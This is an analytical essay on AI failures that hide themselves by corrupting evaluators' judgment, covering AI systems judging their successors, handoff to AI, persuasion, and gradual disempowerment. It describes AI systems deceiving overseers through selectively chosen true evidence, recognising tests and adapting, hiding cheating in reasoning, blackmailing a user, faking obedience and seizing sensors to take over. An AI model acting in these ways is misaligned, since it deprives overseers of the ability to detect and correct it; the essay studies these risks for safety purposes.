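# AI failures that hide themselves by corrupting the judgment meant to detect them

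## What makes a failure hide itself

A self-concealing failure in an AI system lowers the chance of its own detection by damaging the evaluator's judgment. The evaluator is the person, group, AI system or procedure that decides whether an AI system counts as safe or successful. The problem has become more pressing as AI companies use their systems to build and test the next ones, because a fault in one system can then affect how people judge its successor.

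Suppose a laboratory has an AI system, A, that the staff use daily and trust. The laboratory has A judge whether its more capable successor, B, is safe to deploy, because A can read more records of B's behaviour in an afternoon than the safety team could in a year. A also writes the summaries from which the staff learn how B and earlier systems behaved and, over the months, what "safe" looks like. If a flaw makes A overlook one kind of bad behaviour, it may wrongly judge B safe. The staff could catch the error if they had a standard of their own, but they learned their standard from A's summaries, which overlook the same behaviour.

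Parts of this arrangement already exist. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in a stock-market filing that it increasingly uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, and that each version of Claude helps to build the next. Claude therefore helps both to build and to test models, though this falls well short of Claude deciding alone whether its successor goes on sale.

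### Handing the work over

The laboratory's position gets worse as fewer people check A's work. Handoff is the point at which AI systems do most of the building, checking and directing of further AI, and human oversight no longer determines safety.

Since February 2025, some safety researchers have used the phrase "passing the buck" to AI for a situation in which AI agents do most of a company's internal software research and human oversight of those agents has little bearing on whether the situation is safe. A company can reach that state without anyone deciding to. For example, one researcher might be in charge of agents that finish 10,000 research tasks a day, each of them four hours' work. That makes 40,000 hours, or the daily output of 5,000 people on eight-hour shifts. If she spends five minutes on each task, she can check 96 in an eight-hour day, just under 1%. She still approves each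 deployment, but she would not know if the agents had made up the safety results.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that by June 2026 human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. People were still reading the code rather than rubber-stamping it, so work had to wait for them, and that delay tempts a company to let them read less.

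Ryan Greenblatt prefers the word "deference". In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* he defines it as having AI systems do virtually all of the work of developing more capable and better aligned successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. ("Aligned" means, roughly, that a system's aims match what its overseers intended.) Deference is full when people trust AI systems with everything and have also lost control, in the sense that they would be in serious trouble if a system sought power for its own ends. Both conditions come in degrees, so a laboratory can defer on some tasks and keep people on the others. The laboratory with A and B has deferred on a single task, but that task determines which system does all the others next year.

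Greenblatt calls deferring in a rush a huge risk, but he does not treat deference as a mistake in itself. He expects that avoiding it will become uncompetitive and eventually infeasible, and he hopes for a "basin of good deference" in which adequate early systems improve later ones.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, distinguishes two kinds of handoff in his March 2026 draft *Types of Handoff to AIs*. Trust-handoff means relying on AI systems that could ruin you if they chose to. Decision-handoff means letting AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a human still signs them. A programmer who lets Claude write most of her code, and who could not spot a security hole if Claude planted one, has handed off trust on a small scale. A programmer who accepts every suggestion that doesn't look insane within two seconds has handed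 off decisions. Kokotajlo's large-scale example is a child king with a Grand Vizier. Nobody overrules the king, but an outsider who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier, who makes the decisions in practice.

Either kind of handoff can happen without the other, though Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine AI systems making all the important decisions under controls so tight that they could not take over. He expects the people in charge of AI programmes to hand off trust too early and decisions too late. If he is right, humans will for a time be weighing evidence and making decisions about systems that could already defeat them. The quality of that evidence, which A writes up, would matter a great deal.

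A reader of the draft saw this and suggested a further category, "epistemic handoff". The reader thought that if a president makes every decision himself but works from briefings an AI system prepares, this begins to look like decision-handoff in disguise. The laboratory's staff are in the same position, because they make the decision about B but get most of what they know about B from A.

Another reader found the vocabulary imprecise. A company's employees could wreck it if they all chose to, yet nobody says the shareholders have handed off trust, and it seems unlikely that anyone will ever make a decision that feels like handing it off. This reader would rather ask how much oversight and how many checks remain. Kokotajlo accepted part of the criticism and agreed that the concepts would be better if they were easier to measure. The objection is a good argument against putting a date on handoff.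 It is weaker against the case of A and B, where the useful question is the narrower one of whether the staff would notice if A were wrong, which a laboratory can partly test by planting errors.

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, but Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the company's prospectus does not define a contribution and that the figure comes from internal records. Anthropic also says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

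By these definitions, Anthropic has not reached handoff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the company for eleven weeks and found human researchers still in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. AI served largely as a research assistant, with some signs that it would soon take a larger autonomous role. Outsiders have to take some of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

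### Three bad outcomes

A failed handoff can end in open takeover, in which AI systems seize power and people can recognise this by the time the takeover succeeds, if not before. It can also produce a misaligned successor, a later AI system, built or approved by earlier ones, whose aims differ from what its overseers intended. Or it can cause epistemic corruption, which is lasting damage to how people or institutions form and test beliefs, rather than a single false belief. One outcome can lead to another; for example, staff with damaged judgment might approve a misaligned successor, which then takes over.

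Open takeover is the only failure that has to become visible, because the people who lose power will sooner or later give an order that isn't carried out. But they may find out too late to respond. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's group, the point of no return falls around September 2027. For at least several months afterwards, the AI systems pretend to be obedient and carry out orders from chief executives and politicians, who are still arguing about policy. By the time everyone learns of the takeover, nobody can do anything about it.

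A misaligned successor may never reach that stage. Kokotajlo compares it to a chief executive hired by a nonprofit's board. She is honest, obeys the board and would never scheme to keep her job, but her values and appetite for risk differ from the board's. After some years the organisation has moved in a direction the board never intended, although she has hidden nothing. Whether the board sees this as a failure depends on whether it still remembers and cares about its original aims.

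Epistemic corruption may never be discovered, because it damages the judgment needed to discover it. Greenblatt lists a catastrophically degraded epistemic environment among the dangers of the period, but he treats it as an outside risk, like terrorists and rival AI projects, that the trusted AI systems would have to manage. In the laboratory, the damage comes from A, the trusted system itself, so asking A to repair it would make little sense.

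### Undetected and self-concealing

Many failures go unnoticed without hiding themselves. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only in Portuguese, and the laboratory tests it only in English. The test was weak before the model existed, and the model did nothing to weaken it further. Once somebody tests in Portuguese, the staff will see the fault and immediately recognise it as one.

Sensitivity is the probability that an evaluator raises an alarm when a failure is present. A self-concealing failure lowers that sensitivity, whereas a merely undetected failure gets past an evaluator whose sensitivity was already low. The test is whether the evaluator would have been better at its job had the failure never occurred. It would have been no better without the Portuguese fault, but without the gap in A's summaries, the staff would have kept a sounder idea of what to look for.

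Anthropic's filings contain a real instance of a weak test and a warning about a failure that corrupts the judgment meant to detect it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that the company told investors in October 2026 that it might not identify a significant acceleration of its own research until after the fact, and a week later added that this had already happened. The cause was delay, because a benchmark can show faster progress only after the research behind that progress is over. The faster research did not corrupt the benchmark. Anthropic responded by no longer waiting for the benchmark, and on 10 November it declared that it had met its safety threshold for accelerating research, based on what it expected from future models. But the same filing warns that as Anthropic uses Claude to speed up its work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes" that people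 would struggle to understand and control. In that case, the acceleration itself would weaken people's ability to oversee it, and a more timely benchmark would not fix that.

A failure can hide itself without the AI system wanting to deceive anyone. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective, and a scheming system would have an obvious motive for weakening its overseers' judgment. But Greenblatt requires that the AI systems people defer to not be scheming and, separately, that they be aligned and competent on work that nobody can easily check. A system that isn't scheming can still fall short on that work.

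Suppose the laboratory trained A partly on staff ratings of its summaries. Busy people rate clear summaries higher than muddled ones, so A learns to leave out the records it cannot classify. A new kind of fault would first appear in those records. After a year, the older staff have half forgotten what such records look like and the newer staff have never seen one, so they leave the category out when they revise the instructions for judging the next system. A has no hidden objective, and if the staff ask about its motives, it can truthfully answer that it is trying to be helpful. A search for hidden objectives would therefore find none, even though the whole arrangement has become less sensitive to faults.

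### What silence is worth

Some invented numbers give an idea of the size of the harm. They are illustrative and estimate nothing about any real system. Say that before A has looked at B, the chance that B is a failure is 20%. Say also that A raises a false alarm on 5% of sound systems. A looks at B and raises no alarm. Bayes' rule gives the chance that B is a failure anyway:

P(failure | silence) = P(failure) × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [P(failure) × (1 − sensitivity) + P(sound) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

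If A's sensitivity is 80%, this comes to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.76), or 5%. Silence has cut the risk to a quarter of what it was, which is what a safety test is for. If a self-concealing failure has reduced A's sensitivity to 10%, the sum is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.76), or about 19%. Silence has then told the staff next to nothing. The same arithmetic for a thousand successors looks like this:

| Out of 1,000 successors | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 10% |
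|---|---|---|
| Failures that set off an alarm | 160 | 20 |
| Failures that pass in silence | 40 | 180 |
| Sound systems that set off an alarm | 40 | 40 |
| Sound systems that pass in silence | 760 | 760 |
| Chance of failure after silence | 5% | about 19% |
| Chance that an evaluator unaware of the damage reports | 5% | 5% |

In the case shown in the last row, an evaluator who does not know about the damage will keep using 80% in the formula and reporting a 5% risk, when the actual risk is nearly four times that. If the laboratory then includes this result in an overall safety assessment, which combines all available evidence to estimate how likely B is to be safe, the 5% will look like a measurement even though it relies on the outdated 80%.

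Suppose the laboratory measured A's 80% detection rate by planting known faults in test systems and counting how many A caught. The rate is correct for planted faults and will stay correct on every re-test, provided that those faults don't affect A's judgment or the staff's. A self-concealing failure does affect their judgment, by definition, so the 80% may not apply to it. An audit would still find no error in that figure, or in the false-alarm rate, which the laboratory measures on sound systems.

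The one clue in the table is that alarms of all kinds fall from 200 in a thousand to 60. But a laboratory reviews only a handful of successors, too few to show the drop reliably, and anyone who did notice it could easily conclude that the systems are getting safer.

The example overstates the problem in one way and understates it in another. It treats every failure as self-concealing. If only half of them are, and A still catches 80% of the rest, average sensitivity is 45% and silence leaves the risk at about 13%, which is lower but still bad. The example also assumes that the staff keep their initial estimate of 20%, but in the laboratory that estimate comes partly from A's summaries. If a year of reassuring summaries has lowered it to 10% while the real chance is still 20%, the staff will take A's silence to mean a risk of about 2%. Repeating the review would lower their figure further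 if each new silence came from the same damaged judgment and they counted it as fresh evidence.

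## The case that corrupted judgment is the gravest failure

A laboratory that wrongly approves an AI system can recover if somebody later sees the mistake and can still withdraw the system. Corrupted judgment threatens that recovery, which is the main reason for thinking it worse than other AI failures. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. Any society that builds powerful AI will make serious mistakes with it.
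2. Societies survive serious mistakes by noticing and correcting them.
3. Noticing and correcting a mistake takes people whose judgment still works.
4. A failure that damages their judgment therefore makes every other mistake harder to correct.
5. It also makes itself harder to correct, because people would need the damaged judgment to see the damage.
6. A failure that removes the remedy for itself and for everything else is graver than one that leaves the remedy in place.

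No single writer makes the whole argument. Those whose scenarios support it mostly claim that such a failure is likely or hard to reverse, not that it would be worse than a takeover.

Societies survive partly by noticing their mistakes, but they also get rid of some that nobody has noticed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence without a sudden takeover, treats culture as a population of ideas and practices that compete to spread. A harmful practice can spread too, but until now it has needed living people to carry it, and a community that it ruined tended to lose out to others. This limited the harm even if nobody in the ruined community understood what had gone wrong. Such correction is brutal, and it would not help a society that covered the whole world.

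People also need power, not just good judgment, to correct a mistake. A prisoner may see clearly that the court was wrong, but he can't free himself. An open takeover takes away people's power in the same way.

People with damaged judgment may still be able to correct some other mistakes. Staff who have forgotten what one kind of AI fault looks like would still notice a fire in the building. Even people with quite poor judgment can correct a mistake that hurts them soon and obviously. They struggle when the results are slow, disputed or visible only through somebody else's report, as is the case for most decisions about whether to trust an AI system.

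### Judging by results

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an early account of how a society might lose its ability to notice mistakes. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks catastrophe probably won't come from a malicious system that surprises its makers. His first scenario starts from the difference between goals that people can easily measure and goals that they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. That method doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals, because it can search vast numbers of strategies for reaching anything measurable.

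People will therefore choose measures that approximate what they want, such as profit as a measure of value to customers, or reported crime as a measure of safety. Under enough pressure, the measure improves without the outcome people wanted. A police force that has to reduce complaints can do so by preventing crime, but also by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Investors who want to do good with their money end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have done good. For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to repair, so they hand over the repairs too, to systems that are also optimizing for measures.

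The police example fits the argument from lost correction well. Complaints are one way a city learns that its police are failing, so a force that suppresses them also makes its other failures harder for the city to notice. Christiano thinks people may never agree that things have gone badly wrong. He expects many to sense it vaguely, but intellectuals to be sincerely unsure, because for some time people really will be getting richer. He also expects any country that slows down to fall behind the others economically and militarily.

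In his second scenario, training also produces systems that seek influence. People can suppress these systems only while whoever polices them understands more than the systems do. Once the systems are cleverer, they can avoid detection and perhaps take over the policing too.

Christiano claims that these are the most important problems if people fail to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. He does not claim that people will fail. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* raises three objections to the idea that the first scenario is likely enough to worry about, although the critic considers none of them decisive.

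In a later story, Christiano imagines a society that handles all this rather well. AI systems run factories, investments and weapons procurement in ways no human can follow, so people judge the systems by their results. The early failures are crude. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. People respond by penalising any result that later turns out to be fraudulent, auditing the auditors, and installing so many cameras and sensors that a cheat would have to fool all of them at once. With each improvement, the systems learn to avoid anything people might later discover and dislike.

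Over time, AI systems also come to build the sensors and write the explanations. People still have automated watchdogs, but some always report that everything is fine, while others always report a danger they can't explain in terms a human would understand. Nobody can tell a real warning from a bogus one. In the end, the machines seize or destroy the sensors, replace the data with endless good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

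Christiano says that alignment is harder in the story than he expects, society is more competent and the outcome is worse, so the story is not his forecast. But it shows one thing "damaged judgment" can mean. The people in it are better educated than people today and their minds are sound, but they can't keep up with the world, and their institutions can no longer tell them what is happening. They would still recognise a disaster if somebody could show them one, so an honest source of information would be enough to solve the problem. That is more hopeful than seeing the evidence and no longer caring about it.

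### Filters on what reaches people

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, thought the story overlooked a more likely disaster. He asked what would stop nations, political factions or individuals from aiming AI-written propaganda at one another until everyone went insane. Christiano answered that people's own AI systems would protect them. He would use his to find out what effect a message was meant to have before deciding whether to read it.

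Wei Dai proposed an attack to test this. Suppose he tells his AI assistant to talk to Christiano in his name, for years if necessary, until Christiano believes some moral theory and starts to spread it. Every message looks like ordinary conversation about philosophy. A filter could compare each message with what an uncompromised Wei Dai would probably say, but people also change their minds for good reasons. If Wei Dai changed his for a good reason, his own assistant might warn him that Christiano's filter would become more suspicious and might block him, which would give him a reason to keep the new opinion to himself. Human progress in philosophy would then depend more on what the filters predicted and let through than on what people thought.

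This failure comes close to preventing its own repair. If the early filters were poor, people would have to work together to improve them, but nobody could tell a sincere proposal for a better filter from another attack.

Christiano had in mind a different kind of filter, which checks how a message would affect its reader, not whether someone has compromised the sender. He thinks recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. A defender who knows everything the attacker knows, including that an attacker sent the message, can correct for any influence the attacker could have predicted.

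Suppose the attacker drafts several messages a person might naturally send and always sends the one that moves Christiano furthest towards conclusion X. One such message could be chance, but after a few, an equally capable defender would notice that the errors all lean towards X. If honest messages were equally likely to lean towards X or away from it, ten in a row would lean towards X about once in a thousand times.

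But the defender has to know how often honest messages would lean towards X, and if X is true, nearly all of them might. Christiano recognised a version of this problem, in which the defender may be unable to tell steady manipulation from good reasoning that leads to X, because only the attacker sees the discarded drafts. He thought this would arise only where the right answer depended on something other people knew and the reader's AI did not, or where the reader wanted to defer to other people anyway.

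He preferred to put off hard moral questions until the dangerous period is over, but worried that people would keep arguing online and tell their AI systems not to protect them. He compared the problem to cybersecurity, writing that it doesn't seem especially hard in principle but may be too hard for civilisation to cope with.

### Persuasion as one force among many

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) raised a milder worry, which he labelled speculation. He imagined tools that take a conclusion and an audience and produce the arguments most likely to convince that audience. He expected the tools to improve slowly and defences to improve too, so that society would become worse at forming beliefs, but not massively worse. He still thought this change important, for much the same reason as in the argument from lost correction. A society that reasons less well is worse at noticing and solving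 problems, including problems with AI.

This could happen without an attack. Kokotajlo expected many people to use the tools on themselves, to become more faithful believers in what they already believed. Since everyone is wrong about something, they would entrench their own errors. One reader added that society might keep as many ideologies as before while each became "stickier", which would still make honest debate harder, and Kokotajlo agreed.

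Another reader replied that the problem was not really about AI, since any change in people's circumstances affects how they deliberate and which values they find attractive. Persuasion is only one such force, the reader argued, and its importance depends on how fast it grows compared with the other skills that shape the future. Otherwise, people ought to be much more worried about education, which also makes them better at arguing. The reader still recommended unusual caution, because AI could bring a sharp change and people whose values had shifted would have no interest in shifting them back.

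Kokotajlo answered that technology might soon change too fast for suitable ideas to appear and spread. He also doubted that recent changes in education had made groups of people much more rational. He acknowledged that reality corrects beliefs more easily than it corrects values, which gives some hope for judgments about facts.

The reader's reply is a good objection to treating AI persuasion as a unique danger. It is weaker against the argument from lost correction, which requires that judgment get worse but not that AI be the only cause. The size of the effect matters more. Neither side had measurements of it, but experiments have since begun to provide them.

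### The trusted adviser

An AI system may not need to be very persuasive if people already have good reason to trust it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a busy politician whose AI adviser aims to convince him of the falsehood that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining him. The AI has earned the politician's trust. When he ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and the AI then spent hours helping him salvage the situation.

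Over a month, the politician hears several criticisms of the adviser. The AI criticizes the adviser to him directly. His chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work. A think-tank report with compelling graphs finds the adviser's foreign-policy suggestions consistently misguided. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI shows him the weakest counterarguments available. He has half a dozen sources for the claim, but all of them lead back in some way to the same AI.

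The politician is not being stupid. He found the system useful, so he trusted it and let it summarise his documents and decide what he should see first. It can then mislead him mostly by choosing which true things to mention. The essay claims that such a system could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning on a loyal adviser, though it couldn't persuade anyone that 1 + 1 = 3.

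The politician could protect himself by checking the AI's work, but checking takes time, and the author expects more trusting rivals to overtake him. A second AI system might expose the lie, but only if it could detect it and had a motive to report it. Even then, the politician might attribute the disagreement to an ordinary mistake or transfer his trust to the second system.

The author pessimistically assumes that the AI systems are misaligned, are trying hard to deceive, may collude, and outperform humans at every task a person could do remotely, and that nobody has taken precautions. The essay gives evidence that AI is reaching powerful people, such as the US defence secretary's announcement in January 2026 that Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI, would operate inside the Pentagon's network. But this access doesn't show that anyone's judgment has suffered.

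A reader objected that decision-makers already live with misaligned advisers. Human experts exaggerate the threats from their own fields and have political biases, and politicians trust them too much or too little, yet democracies survive. The reader expected AI advice to cause about as much trouble, unless events became so hard to follow that politicians had to defer on a massive scale even when they could hear advisers argue against one another. The reader also thought developers were unlikely to let their systems answer freely on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned.

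The author replied that human advisers have been harmless to democracy partly because each could influence only a few decision-makers, and partly because those decision-makers did nearly all the thinking about whether the advisers were right, what they stood to gain and what their opponents said. An AI system could advise much of a government at once, and would also summarise the documents and conversations people used to judge its advice. The author was thinking of many decisions that could be catastrophic together, though none would be alone, rather than of a single fatal lie.

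The two turned out to have been thinking of different systems. The reader had somewhat weaker ones in mind, and agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to the stronger ones on every question of strategy, but still thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for this. That seems right. The danger comes from the model's place between a decision-maker and the evidence, so a laboratory would learn little about it by measuring how well the model argues.

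### Whose judgment has to fail

So far the damage has been to a politician, or to the users of some tool. A society can withstand a lot of bad judgment if somebody sees the mistake and can make others listen. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people review a decision independently, and each has a 20% chance of noticing what is wrong with it. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If each person's chance falls to 10%, the combined chance falls to about 65%, but adding ten more independent reviewers with the same 10% chance would bring it back to about 88%.

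So even widespread damage may be repairable as long as people fail independently. The damage is much harder to repair if all twenty reviewers rely on the same AI summary. If the summary leaves out the fault, they will probably all miss it, and adding twenty more readers of the same summary won't help. This is why the politician's half a dozen sources are worth so little. It is also why a society could lose more from a small flaw in one widely used system than from worse flaws in many unrelated ones.

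A few people's judgment might also matter far more than everyone else's. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the leaders of AI companies as the obvious first targets for a persuasive AI. Its author suspects they would be unusually susceptible, because their business selects for people who expect AI to go well and because people are biased towards things they helped create. This is speculation, but even a critic with perfect judgment can't veto a deployment that a chief executive has the authority to approve. If the executive approves a harmful one, society has suffered a bad decision but not yet a loss of judgment, because the critic can still see the mistake. Whether anyone can correct it depends on how much time and power people have left.

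Tobacco is a useful comparison. Kulveit and colleagues point to the industry's decades-long campaign to influence policy and public attitudes. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* points to the executives who long maintained that smoking was safe. Both treat the example as a warning, and a great many people died because the truth was slow to be accepted. But doctors and scientists outside the industry kept their judgment and eventually persuaded most of the public that smoking was dangerous.

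Kulveit and colleagues add a reason to think that there might one day be no such outsiders. AI systems could gradually replace people in making cultural works, passing them on and choosing which ones spread. Ideas would then succeed partly because they were easy for AI systems to understand and transmit. An idea could outlive the people it ruined, so the old limit on harmful culture would no longer apply. Societies learned slowly and painfully to recognise spam and online radicalisation, and AI could produce subtler versions of both faster than people learned to resist them.

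Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now fall into similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was slight. Companies noticed the pattern and now usually modify their models to prevent it, so Sydney is at least as good an example of correction working as of correction failing.

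The paper's stronger point is that trying to repair one institution can make people rely more on another that is also weakening. For example, people might ask the state to protect them from harmful AI-made culture, but a state that decides what counts as acceptable expression gains power over how its citizens see it. This can happen without any AI system scheming, if companies, governments and individuals follow their own incentives. Kulveit and colleagues claim that the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, and plausibly extinction. They also believe people can still intervene, and they don't argue that the gradual route is worse than a sudden takeover.

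### Graver than what?

The argument's last step compares corrupted judgment with failures that leave the remedy in place. Open takeover also removes the remedy, because people lose the power to correct anything. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano described both obstacles to correction together. Once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, that system could stop them from rolling back the changes. Almost all the "people" (his quotation marks) doing anything in the world would also not want to roll them back.

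Christiano ranks takeover as the worse of his two scenarios. *What failure looks like* describes a rapid change from the world of failing measures to a "much worse situation" in which humans lose control altogether. One reader complained that its wording led people to overlook the violence in both scenarios. By that stage any useful army would consist of robots, and the AI systems that controlled it could dispossess humanity whatever people believed.

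The argument can still hold despite this objection if "gravest" refers to causes rather than outcomes. Kokotajlo reasoned this way about persuasion tools. He wrote that the date that matters is when it becomes too late to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, not when the takeover happens, and that worse collective judgment brings that date closer. On this view, corrupted judgment deserves attention first because it precedes the other failures and makes them more likely. But then much of its gravity comes from the takeover it helps cause. To rank corrupted judgment first in its own right, defenders of the argument would have to show that a society with damaged judgment and no takeover loses at least as much as one that is taken over.

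## The case that open takeover is graver

People who think open takeover is the worst outcome can accept nearly all of the argument that corrupted judgment is a grave danger. But a takeover ends people's power to act on their judgment, so they couldn't undo it even if they saw what had happened. Corrupted judgment may also be easier to recover from than it looks. AI systems that aren't scheming could help people find errors, including the systems' own, and work that only appears to succeed tends to fail once somebody relies on it.

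### Seeing without being able to act

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences of opinion about AI risk, breaks speakers' arguments into chains of reasoning. Two of the pessimistic chains don't require people to overlook anything. In one, used by twelve speakers, a far more capable AI has goals of its own, and because most possible goals have no place for humans, it displaces them, causing extinction or catastrophic harm. In the other, used by four speakers, a vastly more intelligent system can predict and exploit people, who then can't control it, negotiate with it or contest what it does.

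Suppose two countries depend on dams. In the first, flawed AI reports have convinced everyone that a cracked dam is sound. In the second, an AI system has seized the dams and the army, and everyone knows it. An engineer in the first country who finds the crack has to overcome disbelief, which may be hard, but nobody is working to maintain the mistaken belief, and it can fade with time. In the second country, the system is likely to resist anyone who tries to take the dams back, because control and resources would help it achieve almost any goal.

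The contrast is weaker if a scheming system wrote the false reports, since it would keep defending them. But people in the first country would still command their army, and one convincing inspection could be enough to show them that the reports are false.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) observes that researchers tend to regard an AI takeover as an ethical catastrophe, whatever one thinks of the estimated death toll. The likelihood of a takeover is a separate question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an early version of a chatbot that threatened to blackmail and ruin a user, but says it is unclear whether such incidents foreshadow behaviour that could cause people to lose control of AI.

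### Systems that help to find their own faults

Damaged judgment would be less dangerous if the AI systems people relied on helped to repair it. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research develops this hope under the name "basin of good deference". The basin is like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom from any starting point inside the rim, with each roll standing for one generation of AI systems building the next.

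Greenblatt sets scheming aside as a separate problem, along with anything else that would make behavioural tests badly misleading, such as sabotaged training data or a system that acts differently because it recognises a test. This excludes a lot, because the most advanced systems can frequently tell when people are testing them and sometimes adapt their behaviour, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

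The first trusted systems would have to accept correction and shutdown by the people in charge. They would also have to work out how to align their successors, and strengthen any skill that would otherwise lag behind, such as judgment on questions with no quick answer. They must handle outside dangers such as rival projects, which probably means becoming more capable fast enough to stay ahead. They must also decide how to divide their effort among these tasks, including when to hold back their own capabilities until safety catches up.

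Imperfect systems might manage this by working on their own imperfections. The idea extends an older one about corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. A sufficiently corrigible system would help its overseers make it more corrigible, so small defects would shrink over time. Greenblatt hopes wisdom and competence can improve in the same way.

He suggests, as a starting standard, that the systems have roughly the judgment of top human safety researchers and the good faith of fairly virtuous ones. If they can stay aligned through several years' worth of human work, they can use some of that work to learn how to stay aligned for decades. He guesses that most of the difficulty lies in safely matching the experts for even a month. People could fill some gaps, for example by making the strategic choices until later systems can make them well.

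All this takes effort that could otherwise go into making the systems more capable. Greenblatt thinks the extra effort could be negligible, or ten times what the capabilities require, and expects it to shrink eventually. A project would therefore need some lead over rivals and other dangers. Given a good start and a small or moderate lead, such as one month, he tentatively puts the chance that the systems manage the risks at over 90%. The systems could also gain time, for example by coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them.

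The estimate leaves out the chance of getting a good start. Greenblatt writes that it is unclear how the basin works, how easy it is to enter and whether it is real, though he is fairly confident that something like it exists. He finds it more plausible that the basin exists but is very hard to reach. He also warns that developers might be able to improve these qualities but not measure them well. Neither people nor the trusted systems would then know how much work remained.

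That matters a lot for self-concealing failures. Suppose each generation of AI systems inherits the last one's faults, repairs half of them and adds two new ones. If one generation has 20 faults, the next three have 12, 8 and 6, and the number eventually settles at 4, as it would from any starting point.

Now suppose that faults also damage the ability to find faults, and that each one lowers the share repaired by two percentage points. A generation with f faults, up to 25, then leaves its successor this many:

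f × (0.5 + 0.02f) + 2

If the number of faults starts at 10, it falls to 9, then about 8.1, and eventually settles at 5. If it starts at 22, it rises to about 22.7, 23.6 and then 25, by which time almost all repair has stopped. The edge of this basin is at 20 faults. Two laboratories that started with 18 and 22 faults would have about 17.5 and 22.7 after one generation, so they would look much alike although only one was recovering. Each would also count only the faults it could find. In this example, what Greenblatt hopes for can still happen despite self-concealing failures, but only if the first systems have few enough of them.

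One objection to the basin, raised in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that an AI that wants to change itself may not want to change in ways people would like. Some humans grow kinder as they grow wiser, but greater intelligence and discipline wouldn't necessarily improve a serial killer. Greenblatt partly avoids this objection by requiring good aims at the start, but a system whose aims are slightly wrong could still sincerely "repair" its successor to match them.

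### An argument by induction

The case for "passing the buck" to AI includes a more formal version of the same hope. It compares AI agents with the human researchers they would replace, not with a perfect overseer. The agents start out behaving as safely as those researchers. Part of behaving safely is trying to stay safe, so the agents question one another, look for any that only pretend to be aligned, and make their tests harder as the work gets harder. If they preserve their safety at one step as well as human overseers would have, they begin the next step in the same position, and so on to the end of the task.

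The agents must not all go wrong together. If they are copies of one model, a single persuasive idea could spread through all of them, whereas human overseers might have noticed. Errors must also not build up. If each step had a 99% chance of preserving safety and nothing restored it once lost, the chance of staying safe through a hundred steps would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The proposed answer is that each new task shifts the agents' alignment slightly, and their repairs restore it before the next shift. The argument's proponent admits not knowing whether this happens in practice, but adds that the agents could at least investigate the question as well as humans could.

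For self-concealing failures, matching human researchers may be too low a standard. In the laboratory where A judges B, the staff learned what "safe" looks like from A's summaries. Agents that oversaw B as well as those staff would miss the same faults, and the induction would preserve that standard even if it is a poor one.

### Work that has to function

Testing should reveal problems in safety research that only looks good. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people can test much of safety research. He sorts research by how people check it. Some work aims to improve a measure, such as how well a model predicts text. Other work resembles biology or mathematics, where people rely on experiments and proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think and argue, without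 learning the answer in time.

Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science and has some advantages over it. Researchers can examine a model's insides as well as its behaviour, and they can run experiments at computer speed. In one experiment he cites, researchers trained a model not to show bad intentions in its written reasoning, and the training hid the model's cheating without removing it. This looks like a self-concealing failure, since the attempted repair made the reasoning less useful as a warning, but an ordinary experiment exposed it.

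He hopes that large amounts of this checkable work could make conceptual work easier to check too. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can reproduce those results with the model's help. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people who miss such mistakes catch more of them. A method that worked in these trials would deserve more trust on questions nobody has answered.

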